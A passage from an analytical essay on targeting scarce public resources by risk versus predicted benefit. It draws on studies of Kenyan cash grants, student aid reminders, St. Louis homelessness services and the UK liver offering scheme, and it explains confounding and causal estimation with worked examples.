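A larger experiment, with cash grants in rural Kenya, points the other way. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022) studied payments by the charity GiveDirectly of about $1,000 per household, roughly nine months of a household's spending. The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages would receive payments, and the charity enrolled households with thatched roofs there. The analysis covers 4,749 eligible households that interviewers visited 9 to 31 months after the scheduled start, in villages with and without payments.

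The researchers used 16 characteristics recorded beforehand, such as household size, livestock and employment, to predict each household's consumption per person without the money and the effect of the money on its total consumption. They used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, and predicted each household's figures with a model fitted only to other households. They then identified the half of households with the lowest predicted consumption (the deprived half) and the half with the largest predicted effects (the high-gain half).

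Only 26% of the households in the high-gain half were also in the deprived half. If deprivation and gain had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 50%. The deprived half consumed 45% less per person than the high-gain half without the money. The money raised consumption by 64% more in the high-gain half than in the deprived half. For assets and income, the high-gain half gained only about 20% more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even for consumption, one of the working paper's two margins of error includes no difference.

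Household size was the best predictor of both deprivation and gain. Larger households were better off per person and also gained more, perhaps because they had more working-age adults to use the money. Every household received the same sum, so it matters whether one counts gains per household or per person. On a food security index, which is closer to a per-person measure, the two halves gained equally.

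Simpler statistical methods would have made the trade-off look milder than it was. If the estimate of a household's consumption without the money is too low by chance, the household looks poorer than it is and the money looks more effective than it is, because the estimated effect is the difference between consumption with and without the money. Ordinary regression doesn't limit such errors. When Haushofer and colleagues used it to choose households, those households gained less than half of what the regression had predicted, and 20% less than the households they chose with random forests.

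Reminders to students are a clearer case against the second premise. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analyses an experiment with over 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. The colleges sent a random selection of them texts and emails about renewing their applications for financial aid. In 2017 this raised the share who renewed by a non-binding deadline from 37% to 43%. The paper then estimates how much of the gain would have remained if the colleges had reminded only half of the students. This can be estimated for any rule for choosing that half, because the reminders were assigned at random, so about half of the students were treated as the rule would have treated them.

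| Half that gets the reminders | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| Students least likely to renew on their own | Less than a third |
| Students chosen at random | 50% |
| Students with the largest effects, estimated from all their characteristics | 68% |
| Students with the largest effects, estimated from their chance of renewing | 75% |

Helping the students at most risk of missing the deadline was therefore worse than drawing lots. Reminding those most likely to renew did quite well, and starting with students in the middle worked best. The last rule in the table assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same factor. If the factor is 1.3, a student's chance rises from 5% to 6.4%, from 50% to 56.5%, or from 95% to 96.1%. Students in the middle gain most because they are close enough to renewing that a text message can change what they do. A reminder is a weak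 form of help, however, and these results don't imply that intensive support would follow the same pattern.

The Flemish employment service contacts the job seekers at highest risk first, while the Austrian service planned to concentrate on people with middling prospects, because advocates of the plan believed that support does little for those with very good or very bad prospects. Zezulka and Genin simulated both policies with the records of 32,148 Swiss job seekers. Under either policy, 38.6% would become long-term unemployed, or 34.6% with five times as many training places. The choice of programme mattered more. Sending each person to the most effective programme with a free place, instead of a random one, lowered the rate by about 1.5 percentage points, or by 3.7 with the additional places. These gains are probably too high, because the simulation ignores the uncertainty in the estimated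 effects, and the programme with the best estimate is often one whose effect the model has overestimated.

The people at most risk therefore seem to gain most from some kinds of help but not from others, and an agency that has predicted only risk cannot tell which kind it is offering.

### When risk is still the better guide

Ranking by benefit avoids the second premise but requires good estimates of who benefits. Sharma and Wilder fitted a model that predicts effects from people's recorded characteristics, then tested it on people whose data they had not used to fit it. Ranking by predicted effect clearly beat ranking by risk only in the class-size trial, which was by far the largest. It seemed to do better in the job-training trial, but the margins of error overlapped. The other three trials showed no clear difference between the two rankings.

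They then simulated a much better model by giving it people's outcomes. In effect, they ranked people by individual figures like the 50 and −30 above. Ranking by effect now did significantly better in all five trials, but part of this advantage was guaranteed because the researchers used the same kind of figure to rank people and to score the result. In the example, the model predicts an effect of 10 for both pupils, so there is no reason to think the pupil with the 50 would gain more than her classmate, yet choosing her would count as a gain of 50. The simulation therefore exaggerates what even a perfect model based on recorded characteristics could achieve.

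Sharma and Wilder also used this simulation to test how much confounding an agency could tolerate. They distorted the data by removing up to 40% of the people who had received help, starting with those who had the largest estimated effects, and the same share of those who had not, starting with the smallest. When all gains counted equally, ranking by the distorted effects still did at least as well as ranking by risk in every trial. They take this as a reason to estimate effects from ordinary administrative records. That seems optimistic, since the exaggeration also affects this result. When effects had to be predicted from recorded characteristics, ranking by effect lost its lead in the class-size trial as the distortion grew.

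Ranking people by a plain forecast of their outcome is sometimes a better way to find those who would gain most than ranking them by estimated effect. *Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2019) points out that an estimated effect can depend on two forecasts, one for each option, and it then contains the errors of both. Suppose one applicant would gain 14 points and another 10, and each estimated gain has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimates will put the two applicants in the right order only 61% of the time. If people at higher risk usually gain more, so that ranking by risk gets 70% of such pairs right, risk is the better guide. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the estimated effects would be right 83% of the time, more often than risk.

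*Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) gives three general conditions that favour targeting people by predicted outcomes: outcomes are correlated with effects, outcomes are easier to estimate than effects, and the agency only needs to rank people. The New York colleges met the second and third conditions, but ranking the least likely students first would still have failed because those students tended to benefit less.

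The colleges' best rule was a compromise that combined a forecast of each student's chance of renewing with experimental data, which were used only to estimate how the effect of reminders varied with that chance. This requires less data than estimating how the effect varies with dozens of characteristics. Athey and colleagues found in simulations that the simpler model loses its advantage when effects vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the forecast. Liu and colleagues recommend examining how effects vary with baseline risk, and treat a nonlinear relation as a sign that risk alone is a poor criterion. But if the effect keeps rising with risk, even nonlinearly, ranking applicants by risk gives the same order as ranking them by effect. Ranking by risk goes wrong where the effect falls as risk rises, as it did among the students least likely to renew.

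### How much more the worst-off would have to count

The third premise has a milder and a stronger form. In the milder form, the agency still aims at good outcomes but gives more weight to improvements for people who are worse off. Omar's risk would fall six times as far as Ruth's, so Ruth should get the place if a bad outcome for her is more than six times as bad as one for him.

Sharma and Wilder made this precise by giving each person a weight proportional to e^(αb), where b is the person's rank by baseline risk, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. With α = 0 everyone counts equally. Otherwise, a person three-quarters of the way up the ranking counts e^(α/2) times as much as a person one-quarter of the way up, which is about 4.5 times as much with α = 3 and about 12 times with α = 5. They looked for the smallest α at which ranking by risk does better than ranking by estimated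 effect.

In the simulation that used people's outcomes, the required ratio was usually 3 or more, and with only slightly distorted data no ratio up to 100 was enough in any trial. Sharma and Wilder conclude that only extreme preferences could justify ranking by risk where effect estimates are any good. The results were much more mixed with the trials' real characteristics. For the Indian grants and the sore throats, ranking by risk did at least as well even with equal weights. For class sizes, the required α was 5 with slightly distorted data and between 0.5 and 3.5 with more distortion, and that lower range means ratios from 1.3 to almost 6. In the job-training data, as the distortion grew, the result went from no weight being enough to no extra weight being needed and back again, which looks like noise.

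Haushofer and colleagues measured the same attitude with a gamble. A planner who cares only about the total is indifferent between a certain $50 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. A planner who cares more about the badly off will accept less than $50 to avoid the toss, since the loser would end up with nothing. In the working paper, the planner prefers helping the most deprived half over the half who would gain most only if they would accept as little as about $36 instead of the toss when the outcome is consumption or income, or $38 when it is assets. In the published version, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive unless the planner is "extremely redistributive".

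A rough check suggests that the choice between the two halves is closer. Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth less to a person in proportion to how much that person already consumes. An extra dollar would then be worth about 1.8 times as much in the deprived half, which slightly outweighs the 64% larger gain in the high-gain half. These averages leave out the differences within each half, and the researchers' own household-by-household calculation favours the high-gain half at a similar degree of aversion to inequality. Still, the rough check is a reason not to rely too much on the exact thresholds.

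A planner can also select households from both halves. Haushofer and colleagues let the planner pick any half of the households. Under the strongest aversion they considered (a certain $33 instead of the coin toss), the best selection drew 36% of its households from the deprived half if the aim was consumption and 59% if it was income.

Sometimes the weights hardly affect who is chosen. Using data from an American job-training programme, *Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (2026) finds that the gains from training are only weakly related to what people would have earned without it, and are small compared with the differences in those earnings. A planner who is averse to bad outcomes would therefore train nearly the same people as one who isn't.

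### Need as a claim in itself

In its stronger form, the third premise is that an agency owes help to those in greatest need, even if the same help would achieve more for others. None of the trials can refute this, because it does not depend on who gains most. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that they assume the aim is to improve outcomes, and that a policymaker with a different view of fairness may do better to target vulnerability directly. Liu and colleagues also accept that there can be strong moral reasons to put people at high risk first.

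People can have a right to something even when others would make better use of it. If Ruth has a right to housing, she does not lose it because Omar would do better in the same flat. Transplant services face a similar conflict when the sickest patient is not the one who would gain the most years of life from a liver.

Another reason is that people can benefit less because they were already disadvantaged. In Kenya, households headed by widows and households with few working-age adults seemed to gain less from the money. Ranking by benefit would pass them over because of the circumstances that made them poor. Haushofer and colleagues warn that this could deepen existing inequalities and suggest that such households may need longer support or a different kind of help.

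The case for putting need first is strongest when the measured benefit leaves out much of what the help does. Even if a place is unlikely to prevent Ruth's return to homelessness, it gives her some months of safety. The case is weaker if her risk would stay at 0.90 and she would gain nothing else, because the place would not meet her need and Omar would go without it for no purpose. So even an agency that puts need first has to know something about benefit. It could, for example, require that a place lower an applicant's risk by at least 3 points, then rank everyone who qualifies by need. Ruth would then come before Omar, but she would not qualify if the minimum were 10 points.

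Baseline risk is also an imperfect measure of need. A well-paid engineer of 60 who loses his job may be more likely to stay unemployed for a year than a young single parent, but the parent may have no savings and the engineer a paid-off house. An agency that justifies its ranking as helping the worst-off should measure how badly off people are, as the Kenyan study did with consumption per person. It should also say openly that choosing someone like Ruth over someone like Omar a hundred times leaves 25 more people with the bad outcome, and that the people like Omar who go without help had an even chance of a bad outcome to begin with.

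## What past allocations can and cannot reveal

An agency that wants to know who is at risk, or who would benefit, usually starts with its records of people it has already placed. Those records show what happened after each placement, but the caseworkers who made the placements had reasons for them. Suppose a city's records cover 200 households, half of which went to housing and half to a shelter:

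| | Sent to housing | Returned to homelessness | Sent to shelter | Returned to homelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 | 40 (50%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Mild cases | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 42 (42%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

Among both severe and mild cases, the return rate is 20 points lower for households that got housing. Yet in the bottom row, households that got housing have the higher return rate, because caseworkers gave housing mostly to severe cases, who return more often whether or not they get it.

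This is confounding, the distortion that arises when whatever decided who got the resource also affects the outcome. In this city, severe cases make up 80% of the households in housing and 20% of those in the shelter, a gap of 60 percentage points. Severity raises the chance of a return by 40 percentage points under either option. Confounding therefore adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the comparison, which turns a true effect of −0.20 into an apparent one of +0.04.

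### From records to potential outcomes

Comparing cases of similar severity removes the distortion only when two conditions hold. Let R be the option a household received, X its recorded characteristics and Y its recorded outcome.

The first condition is no unmeasured confounding. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who received an option must not differ from those who did not in how they would fare under it. Rahmattalabi and colleagues write this as independence between R and all the potential outcomes, given X. The second condition is overlap. People of every relevant kind must have had some chance of receiving each option, so P(R = k | X = x) > 0 for every k and x.

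The agency wants E[Y(k) | X = x], the average outcome under option k for everyone of kind x, including those who received something else. No unmeasured confounding allows it to look only at those who received k:

E[Y(k) | X = x] = E[Y(k) | X = x, R = k].

For these people the recorded outcome is the outcome under k, so the right-hand side equals

E[Y | X = x, R = k],

which the agency can calculate from its records. Overlap guarantees that there is somebody to average over. For the whole population, the agency then weights each kind of person by how common it is:

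E[Y(k)] = Σ_x P(X = x) · E[Y | X = x, R = k].

Half of the 200 households are severe cases, so the average return rate would be 0.30 if all got housing (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) and 0.50 if all went to the shelter (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3). The raw rates of 0.42 and 0.38 use the same four cells but weight severe cases by 0.8 for housing and 0.2 for the shelter.

Only a random draw meets both conditions by design. Otherwise, meeting one makes the other harder to meet. If caseworkers followed a strict rule, such as housing for everyone with a vulnerability score of 8 or more, the records would contain everything that decided the placement. But nobody with a score of 9 would ever have gone without housing, so there would be no overlap. Overlap exists because caseworkers depart from the rule, often for reasons they don't record.

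### If nobody recorded severity

If the caseworkers judged severity in an interview and never recorded it, the agency has only the bottom row of the table. The same row could come from a city where all households are alike and housing itself raises the return rate by 4 points. Even with records of a million households, the agency could not tell the two cities apart.

Adjusting for an imperfect record of severity can still leave a large error in the estimated effect. Suppose the agency has a severity flag that is correct for 80% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones, whatever service they received. Comparing cases with the same flag status gives an estimated effect of about −2 points, which has the right sign but is much smaller than the true effect of −20 points.

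### If no severe case ever went to a shelter

Now suppose the records do include severity, but caseworkers sent all 100 severe cases to housing, where 50 returned. The mild cases are as before. The effect among mild cases is still −20 points, but there are no severe cases in the shelter to compare with those in housing.

Statistical software will still forecast the missing rate for severe cases in the shelter. A model that assumes housing lowers everyone's risk by the same amount will add the 20-point difference seen in mild cases and forecast 70%. A decision tree that first splits households by severity has only housed households on the severe side, so it will forecast 50%, which implies that housing does nothing for severe cases. A tree that first splits households by service has only mild cases on the shelter side, so it will forecast 30%, which implies that housing harms severe cases.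 All three models reproduce every rate in the records exactly, so testing them against those records cannot show which forecast is right.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues met this problem in data on homeless young people from 16 American communities, where some groups had never received certain options. They excluded from their optimisation anyone whose estimated chance of receiving an option was below 0.001, and left them under the existing policy. This precaution is sensible, but the cut-off seems low, because in their own simulations a method that relies only on weighting people by these chances went wrong once the smallest chance fell below 0.05.

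### Combining two models

An agency can compare households within each group when they differ on one yes-or-no characteristic, but with dozens of characteristics hardly any two households match, and the agency needs a model. It can predict how each person would fare under option k (m_k), or estimate each person's chance of receiving k (p_k, often called the propensity score). The doubly robust method that Sharma and Wilder applied to randomised trials uses both. To estimate the average of Y(k), it takes the prediction m_k for everyone, adds the correction (Y − m_k) / p_k for those who received k, and averages the results across everyone. Researchers know p_k in a trial, but an analyst using ordinary records has to estimate it.

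The name comes from the fact that the estimate is right, in a large enough sample, if either model is right. In the 200-household city:

| Outcome model | Placement model | Estimate for housing | Estimate for shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses severity | Gives everyone a 50% chance | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ignores severity | Uses severity | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ignores severity | Gives everyone a 50% chance | 0.42 | 0.38 |

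For the shelter in the second row, the outcome model predicts a return rate of 0.38 for every household. The 20 severe cases in the shelter returned at a rate of 0.70, which is 0.32 higher than predicted. Each had a one-in-five chance of being there, so each counts five times, which gives 20 × 0.32 × 5 = 32. The 80 mild cases returned at a rate 0.08 lower than predicted and count 1.25 times each, which gives 80 × (−0.08) × 1.25 = −8. Dividing the net error of 24 by the 200 households gives 0.12, so the corrected estimate is 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50.

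If nobody recorded severity, neither model can account for it, and the agency is in the third row. The method can't make up for missing characteristics, although it protects against using the recorded ones badly.

Rahmattalabi and colleagues estimate, using a doubly robust method, that 63% of young people would stably exit homelessness under the questionnaire's recommended cut-offs, 66% under first come, first served, and 75% under the researchers' own optimised rule. The agencies' actual placements, which often departed from the cut-offs, reached 73%. Caseworkers may have known things about these young people that the 54 recorded features leave out. If so, that knowledge is an unmeasured confounder, and it could easily account for the two-point difference between the optimised rule and the actual placements.

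### Risk under past care

Past allocations can also mislead an agency that only wants to know baseline risk. Among the 200 households, 54% of severe cases and 26% of mild cases returned, a gap of 28 points. If every household had received the same option, the gap would have been 40 points, whichever option it was. Severe cases got more help, which narrowed the gap, so a risk model fitted to these records would understate the effect of severity.

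If one group gets enough extra help, the order can reverse. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that one of the models learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that they died less often than other patients. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the model would have sent pneumonia patients with asthma home, without the care that had made their risk low.

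Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, but the team judged them too risky to use on patients because nobody could see what other patterns of this kind they had learned. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to the records of 14,199 of the patients. It showed the same pattern for asthma, and it also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which they suspect has a similar cause. They propose deleting the model's term for such a condition or having an expert redraw it. This can get the direction right, but the expert has to guess the size of the correction because none of the 46 recorded features describes how intensively a patient was treated.

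Testing the model on patients outside its training data would not have revealed the problem, since they had received the same care. The asthma rule would have slightly improved the model's measured accuracy. Liu and colleagues note that most deployed decision systems are judged by this kind of predictive accuracy.

### Outcomes that past decisions hide

Sometimes a past decision leaves no relevant outcome to record. A judge finds out whether a defendant will come back to court only if the judge releases the defendant on bail. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses this case to explain why it is hard to tell whether a model would make better decisions than a judge. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants. Similarly, an agency that doesn't track the people it turns away has no data on how people fare without its help.

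*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail, even when the records contain everything the decision-maker saw. One reason is a lack of overlap. If no judge ever releases a certain kind of defendant, there are no similar released defendants to give more weight to. Where experts nearly always make the same decision, the paper proposes using that decision to fill in the missing outcomes. This is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but it preserves any mistake they share.

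Missing outcomes can also be counted as successes. *Assessing Racial Heterogeneity in "Housing First" Supports' Effectiveness Among Older Adults*, a study of Los Angeles County, counts a person as not having returned if the service records show no later contact. That includes people who moved to another area and people sleeping outside whom no outreach worker found. The study argues that both are less of a problem in a county so large and with so much outreach. But if people move away more often after one service than after another, the first will look better than it is.

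### The homelessness studies

The records that Kube, Das and Fowler used avoid part of this problem. In St. Louis, about 75 agencies recorded whom they served, and a central hotline logged requests for help. A household counted as returning if it asked for help within two years of leaving the system, whether or not it got any. In the main study, Kube and colleagues counted 3,987 returns among 13,940 households. Records of services alone would have missed almost half of these returns, because the household had called the hotline but not received another place.

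The raw return rates were 14% after homelessness prevention, 34% after transitional housing, 40% after rapid rehousing and 43% after a shelter stay. Prevention went mostly to people who still had a home, so these rates do not measure the services' effects. To adjust for such differences, the researchers used Bayesian additive regression trees. Each tree sorts households by a few yes-or-no questions and raises or lowers the forecast slightly. The method starts with very simple trees and repeatedly makes random changes, keeping mostly those that improve the fit to the data and favoring small trees. In the 2019 study, Kube and colleagues kept 1,000 versions of the whole set of trees for each forecast. The forecast is the average over these versions, and their spread indicates how uncertain it is. To forecast a household's outcome under another service, the researchers changed only the service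 in its record and ran the model again.

For each of the four services, the main study's predicted total of returns was within half a percent of the actual total. But in the 200-household city, a model that ignores severity would match the actual totals exactly, predicting return rates of 42% for housing and 38% for the shelter, and still be wrong about which service is better.

The model predicted that 10,030 of the 10,492 households eligible for prevention would do best with prevention. Most of the others would do best in transitional housing. There were not enough places for this, so the optimal allocation moved households, on balance, from rehousing to transitional housing, from transitional housing to prevention, and from prevention to shelters. The 21% of households that would lose mostly had a home when they asked for help. Among home owners without a subsidy, 43% would lose and 3%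 would gain. Among households coming from substance abuse treatment, 2% would lose and 81% would gain. Households that would lose averaged $2,009 in monthly income and 1.4 children, compared with $872 and 0.5 children for those that would gain.

Which groups an allocation favours also depends on whether their outcomes are compared with their worst option or their best. Suppose families have a 60% chance of staying housed in their worst service, 90% in their best and 78% in the one they get, while the figures for single adults are 50%, 60% and 57%. The allocation favours families when measured by gain over the worst option, which is 18 points for them and 7 for single adults. It favours single adults when measured by shortfall from the best option, which is 3 points for them and 12 for families. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* found a conflict of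 this kind in the St. Louis records, where the actual placements favoured households with children by one measure and households without children by the other.

Kube and colleagues found it striking that their optimal allocation helped people in greater need, but part of this result may be an artefact. They treated people coming from hospitals, jails and detox centres as eligible for prevention, which helps people keep their homes. Many of these people probably had no home to keep, and the forecasts for them relied heavily on how prevention had worked for people who did.

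Kube, Das and Fowler (2023), in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, corrected for this by considering prevention only for households that did not yet meet the federal definition of homelessness. Otherwise, the comparison would change whether a household had a home as well as which service it got. All 4,942 of these households were predicted to do best in prevention. For the remaining 5,101, the average advantage of transitional housing over rehousing was 2 points, with a 95% interval from 12 points better to 7 points worse. The allocation with the fewest returns would prevent 113 returns but increase the budget by over a million dollars, or 25%.

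They also tested simple rules, under which homeless households with at least two health or substance problems go to transitional housing if there is a place, families with children but no such problems go to rehousing, and all other households enter a lottery. The rules lowered predicted returns by one point and saved some money.

The 2019 study reports no eligibility limit. Treating people without a home as eligible for prevention may also help explain why it predicted a much larger gain than the main study, but the samples and features differed too.

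All three studies assume that the recorded characteristics capture everything that affected both the placement and the outcome. This assumption is more plausible because St. Louis providers worked first come, first served and did not score households for vulnerability, so the service a household got depended partly on what was free that week. But the researchers say that caseworkers' decisions confounded the data. In the 2019 records, the return rate for households in prevention was 26 points lower than for the others, and adjusting for recorded characteristics reduced this gap to just under 12. Since those characteristics explain more than half of the raw gap, others that caseworkers did not record could plausibly explain some of the rest. The model's uncertainty intervals don't cover this possibility, because they are calculated on the assumption that nothing relevant went unrecorded.

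### What is left without the assumption

An agency that doubts the assumption can still put bounds on the effect of housing. Charles Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, worked out what records imply if one assumes nothing about why people received what they did. Suppose again that nobody recorded severity. Of the 200 households, 42 returned after housing. If the 100 that went to the shelter had received housing instead, all of them might have stayed housed, or all might have returned. The return rate with housing for everyone is therefore between 42/200 = 0.21 and 142/200 = 0.71. For the shelter, the same reasoning gives 0.19 to 0.69. The effect of housing is therefore between 0.21 − 0.69 = −0.48 and 0.71 − 0.19 = +0.52.

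For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always one unit wide and includes zero, so it can never show on its own that a service works. Adding a credible assumption narrows it. If the agency is confident that caseworkers gave housing to households with worse prospects, then housing everyone would lead to a return rate of at most 0.42, and sheltering everyone to one of at least 0.38. The effect of housing is then between −0.48 and +0.04. A city with plenty of places could reasonably decide to house everyone on this basis, since doing so would raise the return rate by at most 4 percentage points compared with sheltering everyone, and could lower it by as much as 48. Such ranges are less useful when places are scarce, because the ranges for two groups usually overlap, so the agency can't use them to decide which group should go first.

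Sensitivity analysis takes an estimate and calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to overturn it. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this reasoning to defend the link between smoking and lung cancer. If smokers had nine times the risk of non-smokers only because of some hidden trait, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could name a plausible candidate.

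The calculation at the start of this section works for small cases. The third homelessness study estimated that prevention lowers returns by 5.5 percentage points compared with transitional housing. Suppose that having relatives who can lend money lowers the chance of a return by 15 points. This trait would explain the whole estimate if it were 37 points more common among households in prevention than among otherwise similar households in transitional housing, since 0.15 × 0.37 ≈ 0.055. A gap that wide seems unlikely for one trait, but smaller gaps in several traits could together explain the estimate.

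### Checking the methods against an experiment

Robert LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tested such adjustments where the right answer was known, using National Supported Work, the American job-training trial that Sharma and Wilder also analysed. Men who were randomly assigned a place earned about $900 more in 1978 than those who were not. LaLonde then replaced the experiment's control group with men from national surveys, as a researcher without an experiment would have had to do. The trainees earned over $15,000 less than one survey group. After the usual statistical adjustments, estimates of the program's effect ranged from large losses to gains, and the usual checks did not reliably identify the estimates close to the truth.

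Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba (1999) were more optimistic in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*. They kept only trainees with an additional year of earlier earnings on record and compared them with survey members who had a similar estimated chance of being trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental result for this group, about $1,800. Jeffrey Smith and Petra Todd (2005) replied in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* that this success depended heavily on which trainees and characteristics the analysis included.

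Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu (2024) reanalyzed the data in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades*. They found that modern methods, including doubly robust ones, give similar answers where the groups overlap well. But the methods can agree and still be wrong, because they can all lack the same variable. Imbens and Xu recommend placebo tests, such as estimating the "effect" of training on earnings from before the training began, which should be zero. An agency with records from before its placements can run the same test. Most of this debate is about one average effect, though, and an allocator needs a separate estimate for each kind of person.

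### Errors that change the ranking

An allocator can put the right group first even when its estimates are wrong. Suppose housing lowers returns by 20 percentage points among severe cases and by 10 among mild ones, and that caseworkers favour motivated applicants but nobody records motivation. If this inflates the estimated benefit by 8 points in both groups, the estimates are 28 and 18, and the agency will still put severe cases first. If caseworkers instead accept every severe case and look for motivation only among mild ones, the estimates might be 20 and 25. The agency would then put mild cases first, and every hundred places would prevent 10 returns instead of 20.

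In a full table of forecasts, as in the example of three households, an error that shifts all of one household's forecasts equally doesn't change which allocation is best. Neither does an error b_k that shifts every household's forecast for service k equally, as long as households fill all C_k places in that service. The error then adds b_k C_k to the expected returns under every allocation, so the predicted differences between allocations stay the same. If prevention looked 5 points too good for every household in St. Louis, the optimal placements and the predicted gain would not change, but the error would matter for deciding whether to fund more prevention.

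The harmful errors are those that depend on the combination of household and service. Sharma and Wilder's simulated confounding partly produced such errors, because it selected people by their estimated treatment effects. The suspect forecasts in the main homelessness study also have errors of this kind. If prevention works about as well as predicted for families with a lease but much worse than predicted for people leaving a detox centre, then the optimal allocation moved prevention places from people they would have helped to people they would not.

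## How the choice of outcome and horizon decides who benefits

An agency can forecast an outcome perfectly and still help the wrong people if it cares about a different outcome. The homelessness studies forecast new requests for help, but the city presumably cares about whether people have safe and stable homes, which its records do not show.

### Outcome, horizon and proxy

The measured outcome is what an agency records about each person and uses to compare allocations. The horizon is the period over which it counts that outcome. A proxy is a measured outcome that stands in for something the agency cares about but does not record. In St. Louis, the measured outcome was a new request for help, a proxy for losing a home, and the horizon was two years. A household that moved into its car and never called the hotline therefore counted as a success, as did one that lost its home in the 25th month.

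An inaccurate proxy can still lead to the right allocation. Suppose only half of the households that lose a home call the hotline, and this share is the same for every kind of household and every service. The differences between services then appear half as large as they are, but the best allocation stays the same. A proxy does harm when the share varies. If families call 80% of the time and single adults 40%, a service that saves 10 homes per hundred households in either group will appear to save 8 among families and 4 among single adults, so families will get the places.

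In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a commercial algorithm that American hospitals and insurers used to choose patients with complex illnesses for extra care. It predicted the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for need. The forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same records. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted cost, and about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions.

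### Offering livers by predicted gain

The horizon can matter as much as the outcome, as the UK's National Liver Offering Scheme shows. Before 2018, the local transplant centre was offered a donated liver first and usually gave it to its sickest suitable patient. Since March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation, has offered most livers from brain-dead adult donors to named patients anywhere in the country, ranked by a Transplant Benefit Score. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* as the first scheme they know of that offers organs by statistically predicted benefit.

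The planners compared three goals, which the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, explains in its guide to the scheme. Ranking by need gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. Ranking by utility gives it to the patient who would live longest with it. Ranking by benefit gives it to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

The score uses one model for each side of that difference. Let S₀(t) be a patient's predicted chance of being alive after t years without a transplant, and S₁(t) the chance with the liver on offer. The score is the area between the two curves over five years:

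score = ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₀(t) dt.

Each integral is the time the patient can expect to live within the next five years. This differs from the patient's chance of being alive in five years, which popular accounts often say the score compares. Suppose two patients would both certainly survive five years with a transplant, but without one, the first would die after a month and the second after four years. A transplant raises both patients' chance of being alive in five years from 0 to 100%, but within those five years it adds 4.9 years of life for the first and 1 year for the second.

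According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation from the time of the launch, the first model was based on the records of 4,519 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and the second on those of 2,925 people who received a transplant in the same years. Both models include the patient's age, blood tests and type of liver disease. The second also includes donor information, so a patient's score changes with each liver offered.

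The planners also had to decide when to start counting survival. Counting only from the day of the transplant would have left out people who died waiting, and a scheme could have looked better simply by choosing healthier recipients. The UK therefore judges its schemes by survival from the day a patient joins the list, as *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* notes.

On this basis, the planners simulated what would have happened to 1,287 people who joined the list in 2013, when 629 donors were available:

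| Rule | Died or became too ill for a transplant | Expected patient-years |
|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Ranking patients by benefit performed best, with 681 additional patient-years, and the planners recommended it. Ranking by need prevented just as many deaths and achieved 606 of those patient-years (89%), so predicting how long people would live after a transplant added very little.

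### Why older patients score higher

In 2024, researchers in Edinburgh showed who gains from this design. They modelled the score using data on 1,808 patients from the city's transplant unit, supplemented with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 and over were no sicker than those aged 25 to 49 on the standard British measure of liver disease, which doctors calculate from blood tests. Their median predictions, in days within the five-year limit, were very different:

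| | 60 and over | 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with a transplant | 1,599 | 1,573 |
| Survival without a transplant | 263 | 861 |
| Difference | 1,336 | 712 |

(The median scores were 1,317 and 706. They differ slightly from the last row because a difference between medians is not the median difference.)

The older group's advantage in the last row is 624 days, of which 26 come from survival with a transplant and 598 (96%) from survival without one. With a transplant, both groups are close to the five-year maximum of 1,826 days. A woman of 30 who would live another 40 years with a new liver therefore gets hardly more credit than a man of 65 who would live another six.

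Narayanan, Wang and colleagues conclude in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score mostly measures need. About 85% of recipients survive five years, so expected survival with a transplant, capped at five years, is around four and a half years for most kinds of patient and barely affects the ranking. They quote a patient group that warned in 2015, three years before the launch, that the cap would understate what younger patients stood to gain. The developers chose five years because they lacked longer follow-up data.

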